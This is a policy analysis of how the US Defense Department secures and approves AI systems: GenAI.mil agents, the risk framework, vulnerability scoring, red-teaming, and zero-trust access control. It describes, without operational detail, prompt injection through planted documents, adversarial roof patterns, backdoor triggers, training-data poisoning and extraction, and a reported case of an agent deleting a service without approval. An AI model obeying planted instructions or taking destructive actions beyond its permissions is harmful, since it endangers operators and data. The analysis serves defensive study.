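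Restricting each agent's permissions is probably the best protection for files, because it works whether or not anyone has foreseen the attack. Clever wording cannot make an assistant send a message if it has no connection to the mail system. But staff want agents because they can search widely and act, and those same abilities increase the risk. Somebody also has to decide what access each of more than 100,000 agents needs. Permissions depend on correct data labels as well. In October 2026 the department began a pilot that uses AI to manage classification, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If the AI in such a system sets labels after reading the documents, a sentence planted in a document could perhaps change who may open it.

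Human approval works well for outputs an officer can judge quickly, such as a request to send a named file to an unfamiliar address. It works badly for summaries, which the officer cannot judge without reading the reports behind them. Breaking Defense notes that users of GenAI.mil are supposed to review an agent's drafts before submitting them, but reviewing the draft alone would not reveal that it had left out a tank. People also stop reading approval requests if they get too many, so designers should save them for actions that are rare and hard to reverse.

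Lopez suggests in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion". Comparing opinions helps against a fault in one model, and perhaps against a prompt injection written for one model. It helps less against a false report, because all three assistants would read the same report.

### The argument over wide use

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the whole workforce in his launch message that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". The main reason is to save time. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, gave the example of a report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours but that an assistant can help them finish in five (DefenseScoop, 2026). He acknowledged "risk in everything" but said that GenAI.mil has guardrails. Andrew Mapes, then acting deputy head of the AI office, told a conference that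 the department is in a race and cannot take five to ten years to introduce each new tool.

Officials can also argue for assistants on security grounds. Thapa and colleagues warn about "shadow AI", the use of unapproved tools without logging or review. Staff who know from home use what a chatbot can do will be tempted to paste work documents into one if the department offers nothing similar. An approved platform keeps those documents in an environment the department controls and lets the department see how staff use the tools. This is a strong argument for providing assistants, but not for giving them broad permissions.

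Cody (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, argues that more users give an enemy more credentials, stored projects and software connections to probe. He says conversation with an assistant feels informal, and cites research in which people disclosed more to a conversational program than to other people or to questionnaires. He doubts that training can keep millions of users careful for years. He also repeats officials' warning that a model could combine unclassified facts into something classified. He gives no example of a breach on GenAI.mil, and he accepts that wide use may bring a real advantage.

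Critics of agents have more concrete cases, although these are civilian and involved no attacker. Breaking Defense repeats a report that an Amazon agent called Kiro caused a 13-hour outage when it tried to upgrade a service by deleting and rebuilding it. Nobody had required the agent to get approval first. If an agent can do this by mistake, instructions planted in a document could presumably make it do the same.

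The two sides are partly talking about different uses. Michael's report to Congress draws on papers that a staff member has chosen and loaded, and people will read the result closely before sending it. An enemy has few ways to interfere, and the tool saves a lot of work. The river-crossing summary is produced under time pressure, from text that an enemy can write, for someone who will act on it. If an agent also holds its user's full permissions, files are at risk too. The department's published figures on users, sessions and agents do not distinguish between these uses, so outsiders cannot tell how much of GenAI.mil's growth comes from the riskier one. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would require new reporting on the commercial models that the department uses. A useful figure to request would be the share of agents that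 can both read outside text and change or send files.

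## How the US Department of Defense rates and approves AI systems

Every system on a US defence network, including NGC2 and GenAI.mil, needs an official's approval before it goes into service. The department calls this approval an authorisation to operate and grants it through the Risk Management Framework (RMF), a NIST process. Cruz and colleagues drew on their experience of the RMF for their 2021 hazard ratings, and Chiulli's role as NGC2's authorising official comes from the RMF. The process still examines the computers around a model more closely than the model itself.

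### One aid through the seven steps

Suppose an Army brigade wants Roadwatch, a fictional decision aid that finds vehicles in drone video, ranks them by importance and shows the list to an intelligence officer.

The first step, preparation, largely means finding an authorising official with the right powers and learning what that person expects. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that this can take a long time. No central directory lists the officials, and the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, each for a different field. Some officials keep their forms on portals that outsiders cannot open. If Roadwatch also used raw intelligence, it would probably need a second approval under the intelligence agencies' rules.

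The team then categorises the aid by how much harm would follow if someone read its data (a loss of confidentiality), changed the data (integrity) or made the aid unavailable when soldiers need it (availability). Each gets a level of low, moderate or high. For Roadwatch the levels might be:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone video | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
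| Vehicle positions and ranking | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Training images and labels | Moderate | High | Low |
| Whole system | Moderate | High | Moderate |

The bottom row takes the highest level in each column. These levels measure only how much harm an attack would do. Integrity matters most for deception, because a false position can do great harm even if nobody steals anything. But a truck under a printed pattern also makes the ranking wrong, without anyone changing data inside the system. The team would be right to rate integrity as high, yet most of the controls that follow from that rating guard against tampering.

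The third step is to select those controls. NIST's catalogue has more than 1,000, and several hundred apply to most military systems. For Roadwatch they might include integrity checks on the model file, a rule that two people approve any change to it, and logs of who edited which label. Carroll reports that authorising officials rarely write down which controls matter most to them. Some want every control in place at the start, while others accept a critical few.

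In the fourth step, engineers put the controls in place and collect evidence that they work. An application designed for an approved platform can inherit more than 80 per cent of its controls from it. This saves a lot of work, but a weakness in the platform affects every application on it.

In the fifth step, an assessor checks the evidence. The methods range from reviewing documents to a physical audit, and the quality of the assessment depends heavily on the assessor. In Carroll's hypothetical example of an AI drone swarm, the assessor has a week or two and no experience with AI. She calls the result of such reviews "compliance theater" because people complete the checklist without understanding the risks.

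The authorising official then decides whether the mission justifies the remaining risk. The official can approve the aid for up to three years, approve it with conditions or refuse. Some officials have only a few staff and are responsible for hundreds of systems, so they may judge a programme by how complete its paperwork looks. They are held accountable for breaches but not for delays, which gives them a reason to ask for more documents.

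Suppose the scans of Roadwatch found two serious flaws in its video software, which engineers have fixed, and the detector found 88 per cent of the vehicles in a set of test images. An official could reasonably approve Roadwatch on this evidence, even though neither result shows whether the detector would still find vehicles if the enemy painted their roofs.

The last step, monitoring, continues as long as the aid is in use. The team must report significant changes, but Carroll notes that nobody has defined "significant" precisely. A team with an urgent update may therefore have to choose between installing it without asking and waiting months for a review.

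### What the tailoring guide adds for models and data

The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts these steps to AI. It divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure that hosts it, meaning the servers, storage and networks. Only the infrastructure needs an authorisation to operate. The team assesses the model separately and adds the results to the infrastructure's file.

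If the brigade replaced Roadwatch's detector with a new version, it would therefore usually not need a new authorisation, though the official can still require one and should if the risk has changed. Not requiring one for every update is sensible, since a model may be out of date before anyone uses it if approval takes months. But two models on the same server can respond very differently to the same deception, and a scan of the new file would not reveal the difference.

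The guide is most useful on training data. It warns that an attacker may add false examples, change labels, alter the learning process or steal the data to train a substitute model. Its suggested controls include records of where the data came from, limits on who can change the data and checks for unauthorised alterations. The 2025 version added a list of controls to consider for the model, including least privilege, input validation and output filtering.

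It lists 23 threats to models in use, including evasion, floods of junk data, attempts to copy a model by querying it, and continued training after deployment. The last would cover the harmless drone swarms that trained the destroyer's aid to ignore an attack.

The guide offers one short paragraph of general remedies for all 23 threats, such as configuration control, encryption, scanning and monitoring. These help against an intruder who wants to replace the model, but they do little against a pattern placed on a truck to fool it. The guide calls for tests in realistic, contested conditions but leaves the methods to other publications. It says there is no single standard for how much evidence is enough. Teams choose which of its suggestions to follow. It does not apply retroactively to systems in service, although teams should use it in their annual reviews.

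Under the guide, authorising officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although performance figures should inform their decisions. Evasion could therefore go unassessed if officials regard a missed truck as a performance problem and the testers who measure performance regard the enemy deception that caused it as a security problem.

NIST's planned overlays could narrow the choice of controls. An overlay is a ready-made adjustment to a set of controls for one kind of system, which adds some controls, removes others and explains how to apply the rest. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series for AI that would cover generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. Roadwatch's team could start from the overlay for predictive models, and evidence from two programmes that used it would be easier to compare. An overlay could require a test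 against adversarial inputs, but someone would still have to design a good test.

NIST's draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a separate project, offers guidelines for managing AI-related cyber risk across an organisation, whereas an overlay lists controls for a particular system.

### The 2025 construct

On 24 September 2025, less than three weeks after Chiulli signed his memo on NGC2, the Department of War (2025) announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. In the announcement, the department criticised the RMF for relying on static checklists and manual work. The construct has five phases, and the last column below lists what each might mean for Roadwatch.

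| Phase | Purpose | Possible use in Roadwatch |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Build security into the architecture | Store training labels where few people can edit them |
| Build | Carry out the design before first operational use | Sign every model file |
| Test | Validate and stress-test before full use | Attack both the server and the detector |
| Onboard | Start automated monitoring at deployment | Record every change to a vehicle's position |
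| Operations | Show threats on live dashboards | Alert staff if detections suddenly drop |

The main change is from point-in-time checks to continuous ones. Under a continuous authorisation, the official approves the way a team builds, tests and monitors its software, so the team can release updates without a new approval each time. The Air Force's software unit Kessel Run had worked like this since 2018. Live monitoring should catch a strange login or an altered file sooner than an annual review would, but it would catch a hidden truck only if someone also measured what the detector misses. None of the construct's ten principles mentions AI, though one calls for tests that reflect real threats.

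The department has only partly implemented the construct. In 2026 its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told a conference that the overhaul of the RMF and the approval process was under way, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. The Department of Defense's *DoD CIO Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* still refers to training for "RMF practitioners", which suggests that the construct changes how people apply the RMF more than it replaces the framework. Shery Thomas, a Navy IT officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense* that the biggest hurdle is getting people to stop thinking in terms of three-year approvals.

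In August 2026 Carroll thought it was too early to judge the results. She expected the construct to help most with cloud applications that fit existing platforms, and was unsure how much it would help with AI on equipment in the field. Roadwatch would probably still go through something close to the seven steps, with more of the evidence collected automatically.

### What Congress required for 2026

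The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly act that sets defence policy, became law on 18 December 2025. It pushes the department to tighten AI security and to approve AI systems faster.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity that covers threats including prompt injection, model tampering, model theft and attacks through suppliers. Its list of threats does not name physical evasion, but the section also calls for standards that keep AI systems resilient against manipulation. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework that contractors will have to follow for the AI the department acquires. The framework must address data poisoning and insider threats, but the department must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

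U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) sets further duties on training, and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes others concerning a team to oversee AI models. Carroll considers Section 1521, which addresses delays in authorisation, the most direct step Congress has taken on the approval process.

| Section | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | AI cybersecurity policy | 16 June 2026 |
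| 1512 | Report to Congress on current practices and gaps | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Update to Congress on the framework for acquired AI | 16 June 2026 |
| 1515 | AI content in cybersecurity training | 18 December 2026 |
| 1521 | Time limits for approvals, appeals, written reasons for delays, twice-yearly reports | Recurring reports |
| 1533 | Team to assess and oversee AI models | June 2026 |
| 1533 | Department-wide framework for assessing models | June 2027 |

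It is unclear whether the department met the deadlines that have passed. Under Section 1512, the report goes to two congressional committees and need not be published, so outsiders might not notice if it were late. The work on Section 1513 has become harder. Congress wanted the framework to extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks contractors' security. *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the department suspended the second phase of that scheme, due to start in November, and began a review of the whole programme. Davies said the change would remove bureaucracy without weakening the focus on security.

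The model assessment framework under Section 1533 may matter most for countering deception, because it must include testing procedures as well as security requirements. Until the framework exists, each programme must decide how rigorously to test its model by attacking it.

A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee for fiscal 2027 includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities (Section 1501) and a framework for rapidly deploying AI models (Section 1512), though later versions may differ. A reporting programme would fill a gap, because nobody outside the armed forces can say how often attackers have deceived military AI.

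### Why software scores fit models poorly

Assessors rely heavily on scans that check systems against catalogues of known flaws. Each catalogued flaw has a CVE identifier, normally tied to particular versions of a product. A scanner identifies the version a server is running and reports the flaws listed for it. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) considered what would happen if weaknesses in machine learning also received CVE identifiers.

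The existing system works well for a coding mistake in an AI toolkit, because the developer can release a corrected version. But a detector's weakness to adversarial patterns comes from the way the model learns, so many models share it and no single supplier can fix it. Spring and colleagues think the last comparable case in conventional computing was probably in 2008, when practical attacks appeared on MD5, an algorithm for making digital fingerprints of files. Programmers could replace MD5 with a stronger algorithm, but they have no detector that resists every adversarial pattern.

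CVE identifiers also affect which vulnerabilities people fix. US rules require civilian agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, and Spring and colleagues explain that people usually take this to mean those with a CVE identifier. The tailoring guide similarly recommends identifying known vulnerabilities so that officials understand the risks of using a model. A clean scan of Roadwatch would be reassuring about its software, but it would not be evidence that the detector is hard to fool.

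Severity scores cause further trouble. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the score for a flaw that severely damages integrity and nothing else is, in the simplest case,

score = 6.42 × 0.56 + 8.22 × V × C × P × U

with the result rounded up to one decimal place. V depends on how the attacker reaches the system (0.85 over a network, 0.2 by physical contact) and C on how complex the attack is (0.77 if easy, 0.44 if hard). P and U are both 0.85 if the attacker needs no login and no help from a user.

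Suppose two assessors score a roof pattern that hides a truck from Roadwatch. One scores it 7.5 (High) because the attacker never touches the system, the image arrives over a network, and ready-made patterns are easy to print. The other scores it 4.2 (Medium), considering a painted roof a physical attack and a good pattern hard to design. Either score is defensible, since the scoring system was not designed with painted trucks in mind. Under the tailoring guide, engineers must keep working on High and Critical findings, so the choice of score could decide whether anyone deals with the problem.

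Neither score reflects how often the attack works, which can vary greatly with the camera's height, as it did in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation. A software patch normally removes the faulty code, but retraining the model may only reduce the attack's success rate.

Spring and colleagues still see a use for identifiers, because a shared name for a weakness would help researchers who discover it reach the people who run affected systems. A name is probably worth having even if the score attached to it means little.

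### Attacking the system instead of scoring it

The National Academies committee that examined Air Force AI wanted testers to imitate an enemy throughout a system's life, from the collection of training data to retraining in the field. After ordinary cybersecurity tests, a red team would attack the model and its data, and testers would turn each successful attack into a regular test.

The committee acknowledged that testers cannot try every possible trigger for a backdoor. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. The committee therefore proposed monitoring models in use for drops in performance. Testers can plant their own backdoor, trigger it and check whether the monitor responds. Monitoring would work best against attacks that degrade the model generally. A trigger that hides one truck might not lower average performance enough for a monitor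 to detect.

Agents are harder still to test. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department promised "rigorous testing". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and found eight underlying assumptions, all of which agents weaken. One is that test results stay valid, but an agent that remembers earlier tasks may behave differently a month later even if nobody has updated it. Another is that testers can specify the inputs in advance, although an agent chooses many of its own sources.

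Errors can also build up over a long task. If an agent takes 20 steps, and each has an independent 98 per cent chance of being right, it gets all 20 right only about 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰). In practice the steps are not independent, because each output becomes the next input, so a tester has to examine the whole sequence.

Richard and colleagues recommend an assurance case, which consists of specific claims, evidence for them, and an argument that the test evidence applies in the field. They think the argument is usually the weak part. Current methods can't support broad claims such as "the agent is safe", but they may support narrower ones. For example, a team could claim that an agent never sends a message outside the headquarters, and enforce this with software that blocks such messages. Each piece of evidence would have an expiry date and an owner, and commanders would keep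 deciding whether the system should stay in service.

Their study covers only agents, but the approach would also suit simpler tools such as Roadwatch's detector. The brigade might claim that the detector finds at least 85 per cent of uncovered trucks in daylight, in open country and from below 100 metres, with the claim valid for six months or until the next retraining. An official could then see at once that nobody has tested the detector on covered trucks. However, many of the methods the proposal depends on are immature, and Richard and colleagues did not assess whether people can supervise agents effectively.

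### Faster approval and independent tests

There is good evidence for the complaint that approval is slow paperwork, though little of it is systematic. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because fixes for known software faults were waiting for approval. In a cybersecurity company's internal survey of 20 projects, approval took up to 36 months, and more than half the projects lost time getting access to portals. Carroll found no government-wide figures, so the typical delay is unknown. Slow approval also directly harms security when it delays the fix for a flaw.

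Much of the delay comes from administrative work rather than testing. Looking for an official, applying for portal passwords and reformatting documents do not reveal any weaknesses. Carroll recommends that the department publish each official's area of authority and most important controls, which would save time without removing any check.

Other ways of saving time are riskier for AI. Carroll would let one official's approval count across the department for defined classes of systems, with exceptions for the most dangerous, such as nuclear command. That makes sense for a server, which works much the same everywhere, but an AI detector that did well in a desert may miss half the trucks in a forest. The tailoring guide lets officials reuse evidence but expects them to check that it suits the new purpose.

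Carroll would also replace much of the checklist with AI red teams that attack systems continuously. They could find a weak password or an open database within hours and repeat the search after every update, which no human team could do at the same scale. They are less suited to the physical attacks covered here. An AI red team can design a pattern for a truck's roof, but people still have to test it in a field with trucks, nets and a drone, because RAND's desert test showed that a pattern that works on a computer can do badly outdoors.

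DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, does part of that work for major weapons programmes. Under the department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, it evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met standards for testing in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size, saying some of its work was redundant.

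The armed services have their own test organisations, so some testing will continue even with a smaller DOT&E. DOT&E could also concentrate on the most dangerous systems. But each service has a stake in the success of its own programmes, and tests against attackers are easy to postpone. The Army's evaluators put off their review of NGC2's vulnerabilities, and DOT&E reported that nobody had rigorously tested the whole missile defence network against cyber-attack. With half the staff, DOT&E will probably find it harder to insist on such tests.

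Faster approval and a smaller test office are separate policies, and the reasons for speeding up approval do not justify shrinking the office. An authorising official who approves an aid in weeks has less time to look for problems, and so needs reliable evidence from someone else. The department could rely on automated scans to approve an aid that sorts maintenance requests, but require an outside team to try to deceive any aid that helps choose targets. Testing Roadwatch this way would take a week, which is probably less time than it now takes to find an authorising official.

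## Zero trust and access by attributes on defence networks

An enemy would find Roadwatch much easier to deceive if every account on the network could edit its data. Since 2022 the Department of Defense has been rebuilding its networks so that no ordinary account has that much access. The new design, called zero trust, checks every request and accepts none merely because it comes from inside the network.

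On a traditional network, users who have logged in can move from one part to another without further checks. Zero trust is based on the assumption that an enemy is already inside, so software verifies users again each time they try to move, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025). An intruder with one stolen login should get no further than that account's permissions allow, unlike on the early NGC2 prototype.

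### Seven pillars and 152 activities

The department sorts the work into seven pillars. The Pentagon's test office commented on six of them in DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers fiscal 2022, when the plan was new:

| Pillar | What it covers | State in fiscal 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Proving who someone is and limiting privileges | Gaps in multi-factor login and in control of powerful accounts |
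| Devices | Checking that a laptop or tablet is safe to connect | Monitoring better but incomplete |
| Applications | Securing programs and the servers they run on | No separate comment |
| Data | Labelling and encrypting files | Some organisations starting to review which data are critical |
| Network | Dividing the network into small zones | Still difficult |
| Automation | Changing security settings by software | In some organisations |
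| Visibility | Logging and analysing activity | Better, and already helping defenders |

According to the office of the DoD's chief information officer (DoD CIO), planners divided the work into 45 capabilities and then into 152 activities, some as basic as listing every user. The "target level" consists of 91 activities, and the "advanced level" consists of the other 61. The target-level activities are due by 30 September 2027, the end of the fiscal year, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive*.

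The 2027 deadline applies to ordinary computer systems. Slides by Resnick (2025), who ran the department's zero-trust office, give 2032 for the advanced level on those systems and a provisional 2030 for the target level on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They list no date for weapon systems, and the inspector general found in April 2025 that the department had not finished its policies for them. A decision aid on a headquarters server therefore falls under the 2027 deadline, but the launcher it advises on probably does not.

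In February 2025 the department's 58 components had completed 14 per cent of the target activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. The strategy had been out for 28 months, and 31 months remained before the deadline. The components had averaged half a percentage point a month and would need 2.8 points a month (86 / 31) to finish on time, more than five times as fast. An organisation can finish many activities at once when it installs a new system, so progress need not be steady. But some components had barely begun to plan. The inspector general checked 11 of 45 plans and found seven complete. One agency had not submitted a plan, and some officials said they first had to find out what equipment they owned. Two months later GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that four of 24 business IT programmes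 had no zero-trust plan.

Progress since then is harder to measure. MeriTalk reports that in March 2026 Jeanette Duncan, chief information officer of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, told a conference that agencies had moved at different rates. In November, less than 11 months before the deadline, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) was still looking for a company to build a prototype of a new department-wide identity system, according to *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026). DISA calls that system the "critical first layer" of zero trust, so some networks will probably miss the deadline or meet it with a weak identity system.

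### One request, step by step

Suppose Captain Reyes, an intelligence officer at a US brigade headquarters, wants to read a drone report about an enemy artillery battery. With attribute-based access control, the network handles her request like this:

1. She logs in with a smart card and a PIN. The identity system looks up her attributes: American, cleared to Secret, intelligence officer.
2. Software on her laptop reports that the department owns it, that its disk is encrypted and that it has the latest patches.
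3. The data store supplies the report's label: Secret, releasable to the United States and Australia, for intelligence and artillery staff.
4. A program called the policy decision point compares these facts with the rules.
5. Another program, the policy enforcement point, stands between her and the data store. It opens the report or refuses.
6. The system logs the request, the decision and the reason.
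7. While she works, the system keeps checking. If her account starts to download hundreds of files at three in the morning, it can ask for her card again or cut her off.

The rule in the fourth step might be

allow = (clearance ≥ classification) AND (nationality on release list) AND (role permitted) AND (device healthy)

and a single false condition is enough for a refusal. This rule covers reading. Editing should have a stricter one, which might let only the report's author and one reviewer change a vehicle's position.

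DISA's existing identity system cannot do all of this. Mitchell reports that its older methods prevent it from evaluating attributes as they change, and that the hub linking the armed services' separate identity systems causes "severe latency". Delay is a particular problem for AI assistants, which may search thousands of passages to answer one question. If an assistant checks 2,000 passages one by one and each access decision takes a twentieth of a second, the checks take 100 seconds. If the passages carry only 12 different labels, the software can decide once for each label and finish in 0.6 seconds. This works only if somebody has labelled the data consistently, and according to the Army's article, labelling and identity management were the two areas where the department most needed to catch up.

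### Two users and one question

Captain Reyes works with Major Cole, an Australian liaison officer who is also cleared to Secret. Both ask an assistant where the enemy battery is and whether it will move. The assistant's software finds four relevant passages:

| Passage | Label | Reyes | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone report: two howitzers in a quarry | Secret, US and Australia | Yes | Yes |
| Patrol report: fresh tracks on the quarry road | Unclassified, US and Australia | Yes | Yes |
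| Intercepted call: the battery will move to a farm at dawn | Secret, US only | Yes | No |
| Agent's report: the battery commander's plans for the week | Top Secret, US only | No | No |

Reyes and Cole should both learn that the howitzers are in the quarry, but only Reyes should learn that they will move to the farm at dawn.

The software must remove passages the user may not see before the language model sees anything. If the model received all four passages and an instruction to keep the intercept from Cole, a cleverly worded question or a prompt injection might get it out. The assistant must also search with the permissions of whoever is asking, not with a powerful account of its own. It also cannot save time by storing Reyes's answer and giving it to Cole when he asks the same question.

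The answer needs a label too. A cautious rule gives it the highest classification among its sources and releases it only to countries that appear on every source's list:

classification = max(Secret, Unclassified, Secret) = Secret

release list = {US, Australia} ∩ {US, Australia} ∩ {US} = {US}

Without that label, Reyes could paste the answer into a shared folder, where Cole would read the intercept. The rule favours secrecy, so one restricted sentence makes a ten-page summary unavailable to every ally. This gives staff a reason to work around the rule.

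Correct filtering can also be dangerous. At 9 a.m., Cole may still believe that the battery is in the quarry and send a patrol past the farm. The assistant could tell him that it has withheld something, but this would reveal that the Americans have another source. A better system might alert Reyes that an ally is relying on an outdated answer and let her decide what to tell him.

### What a model can reveal without opening a file

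The filter fails if the restricted facts are already in the model's parameters. Suppose developers trained the assistant on last month's reports, including an intercept that named the enemy's reserve firing positions. Cole asks where the battery might go next, and the model names the farm. The model opened no file, so the policy decision point had no request to refuse, and the log shows only an ordinary question from an authorised user.

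Models can repeat their training data word for word. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages, some containing people's names and phone numbers, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model (*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, 2021). A filter that looks for copied text would miss a paraphrase.

Developers could give the whole model the label of its most restricted training document, but Cole could not use it. They could train a separate model for each audience, which costs more and gives the allied version less training data. Or they could train on widely releasable material and supply restricted facts only through document search, where the filter works. The last choice is probably best for facts that change daily, since a model trained on last month's positions would be out of date.

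It does not help with aids that rank targets. If an aid uses the intercept and puts an apparently empty farm at the top of the list, Cole can guess why, even if he cannot open any of the evidence. To prevent this, the aid would have to compute a separate ranking for each audience, and the two officers would then plan from different lists.

### Tests of Flank Speed and Thunderdome

The most detailed public account of a zero-trust test on a defence network concerns Flank Speed, the Navy's unclassified Microsoft cloud for email, documents and collaboration. PEO Digital, the Navy office responsible for it, describes two assessments, one in summer 2023 that covered the 91 target activities and one in spring 2024 that covered all 152. The second took two months to prepare and one to carry out, and combined attempts to break in with demonstrations of the service. Participants included Navy cyber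 units, Army threat specialists, MITRE and Microsoft.

The Navy's Flank Speed met all 91 target zero trust activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones, three years before the deadline. The Navy built it from scratch in 2021, when remote work during the pandemic had made its old systems inadequate, so it could include zero trust controls from the start. Most defence networks have to add these controls to existing systems.

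The testers worked as a purple team, in which attackers and defenders cooperate. According to *TechNet Cyber 2025*, conference notes from the technology vendor Carahsoft, a purple team fixes faults during the attack, whereas defenders may take nine months or more to fix what an ordinary red-team test finds. Purple teaming is a good way to improve a network but a weaker way to measure its security, because a real enemy does not tell the defenders what he has just tried. The Navy's account also counts activities in place rather than attacks stopped, and does not include how many break-ins were attempted or how far any of them got.

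DISA's own zero-trust system, Thunderdome, did even better, passing 152 of 152 exercises in tests by red teams and outside parties, according to AFCEA's *DISA's Zero-Trust Transformation Takes Major Step Forward*. GovCIO Media's *Inside the Pentagon’s 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms* dates the tests to April 2025. The year before, Thunderdome had received only an early cyber assessment, according to *Digital Modernization Strategy (DMS)* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office. It also reports that a classified office cloud was the only programme in this modernisation effort to undergo realistic testing in fiscal 2024.

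Older results from the test office (DOT&E) may be better evidence that such defences work. In fiscal 2022 its red teams routinely got through the outer defences of military networks. But at two or more major commands, staff had hardened the headquarters networks so well that red teams could not break in, or move around even when testers gave them initial access. DOT&E concluded that even partial zero trust helps if well-trained people defend the network. It had not yet seen a complete version, and warned that the attackers in most exercises were far weaker than a hostile state would be.

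All these results come from offices and headquarters. The Global Command and Control System – Joint, which gives commanders a shared picture of forces, is closer to a decision aid. DISA postponed cyber tests of the system's current version from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2026 because test sites were unavailable, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

### Delayed maintenance and the Cloud One breach

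Zero trust also depends on how well the underlying computers are maintained. On 10 September 2026 Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads DISA and the department's cyber defence command, told a Washington conference that the military had "postponed and deferred" network maintenance for three decades "to our potential peril". He wanted operators to look after a network as they would a tank and to stop putting off patches, as *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) reports.

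Stanton worried that AI agents can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Defenders used to concentrate on critical vulnerabilities and leave lesser ones for later. The department's approval process also puts critical flaws first, so a chain of three Medium flaws could remain unfixed after approval. If one of the three is in the policy decision point, an attacker might rewrite the access rules.

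In November, hackers breached Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform, Stone and Satter reported for Reuters in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026). The platform hosts applications for operations, personnel, logistics and maintenance. According to ThreatRoundup's *Air Force's Cloud One Breached, Joining a Week of Federal Hacks* (2026), staff found the intrusion during an upgrade, and a source told Reuters that the attackers had used a software flaw. The breach then delayed software updates, which may have left other flaws unpatched for longer.

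Experts who spoke to Bernstein (2026) for *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* took the breach as a sign that zero trust is a goal that keeps changing, not an end state. That is reasonable, but the breach alone does not prove that zero trust failed, because the design assumes that break-ins will happen. The fair test is how far the hackers could move afterwards, which the Air Force has not disclosed.

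### Lost connections, captured tablets and old equipment

An office network can check every access request because its connections rarely fail. At the front, jamming may cut a unit off for hours from the policy decision point, which approves or refuses those requests. If the software then refuses all requests, soldiers lose their map in the middle of a fight, but if it grants them all, the enemy has a reason to jam the link. A compromise is to store the rules and recent permissions on each tablet and let these copies expire.

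The right expiry time depends on what happens when the enemy captures a tablet. Suppose permissions last eight hours without contact. If the captors keep the tablet offline, they can read its stored files until the eight hours run out, but they cannot send false reports. If they leave it connected, it keeps renewing its permissions until someone reports the loss and an administrator cuts it off, which can be done at once. A shorter expiry time therefore gives captors less time to read stored files, but protecting the network depends on quick reporting. A one-hour limit would also lock out every friendly crew that loses its connection for more than an hour.

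Repeated checks of behaviour are also less reliable in battle. If an officer's account is suddenly used to open 50 maps at night from a new location, the user could be an intruder, or it could be the officer herself, whose headquarters is under fire and moving.

Much military equipment cannot take part in these checks. DOT&E points to the 1553 data bus, the wiring that carries commands between components in many aircraft, ships and vehicles. It dates from the 1970s and has no built-in way to verify who sent a message. Engineers can put a gateway between such equipment and the network, but components behind the gateway still accept each other's messages without verification. Attackers can also bypass the gateway by sending malicious data by radio to a system's antenna. In exercises, relatively simple attacks of this kind caused major disruption, and DOT&E warned that defences for ordinary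 data networks, including zero trust, would not be enough against them.

The people who run zero-trust controls also need training. In November 2026, Stanton said that expecting a combat command to cope with a complex zero-trust system without training "is a dream" (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). He proposed letting a corps commander accept risks inside his own part of the network, with a security check on any data that leaves it for the department's wider Secret network. This would let commanders act quickly while protecting everyone else from their mistakes. The corps would still be exposed to its own mistakes, and so would a decision aid at its headquarters, because the aid draws mainly on the corps's own data.

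### Allies and NATO labels

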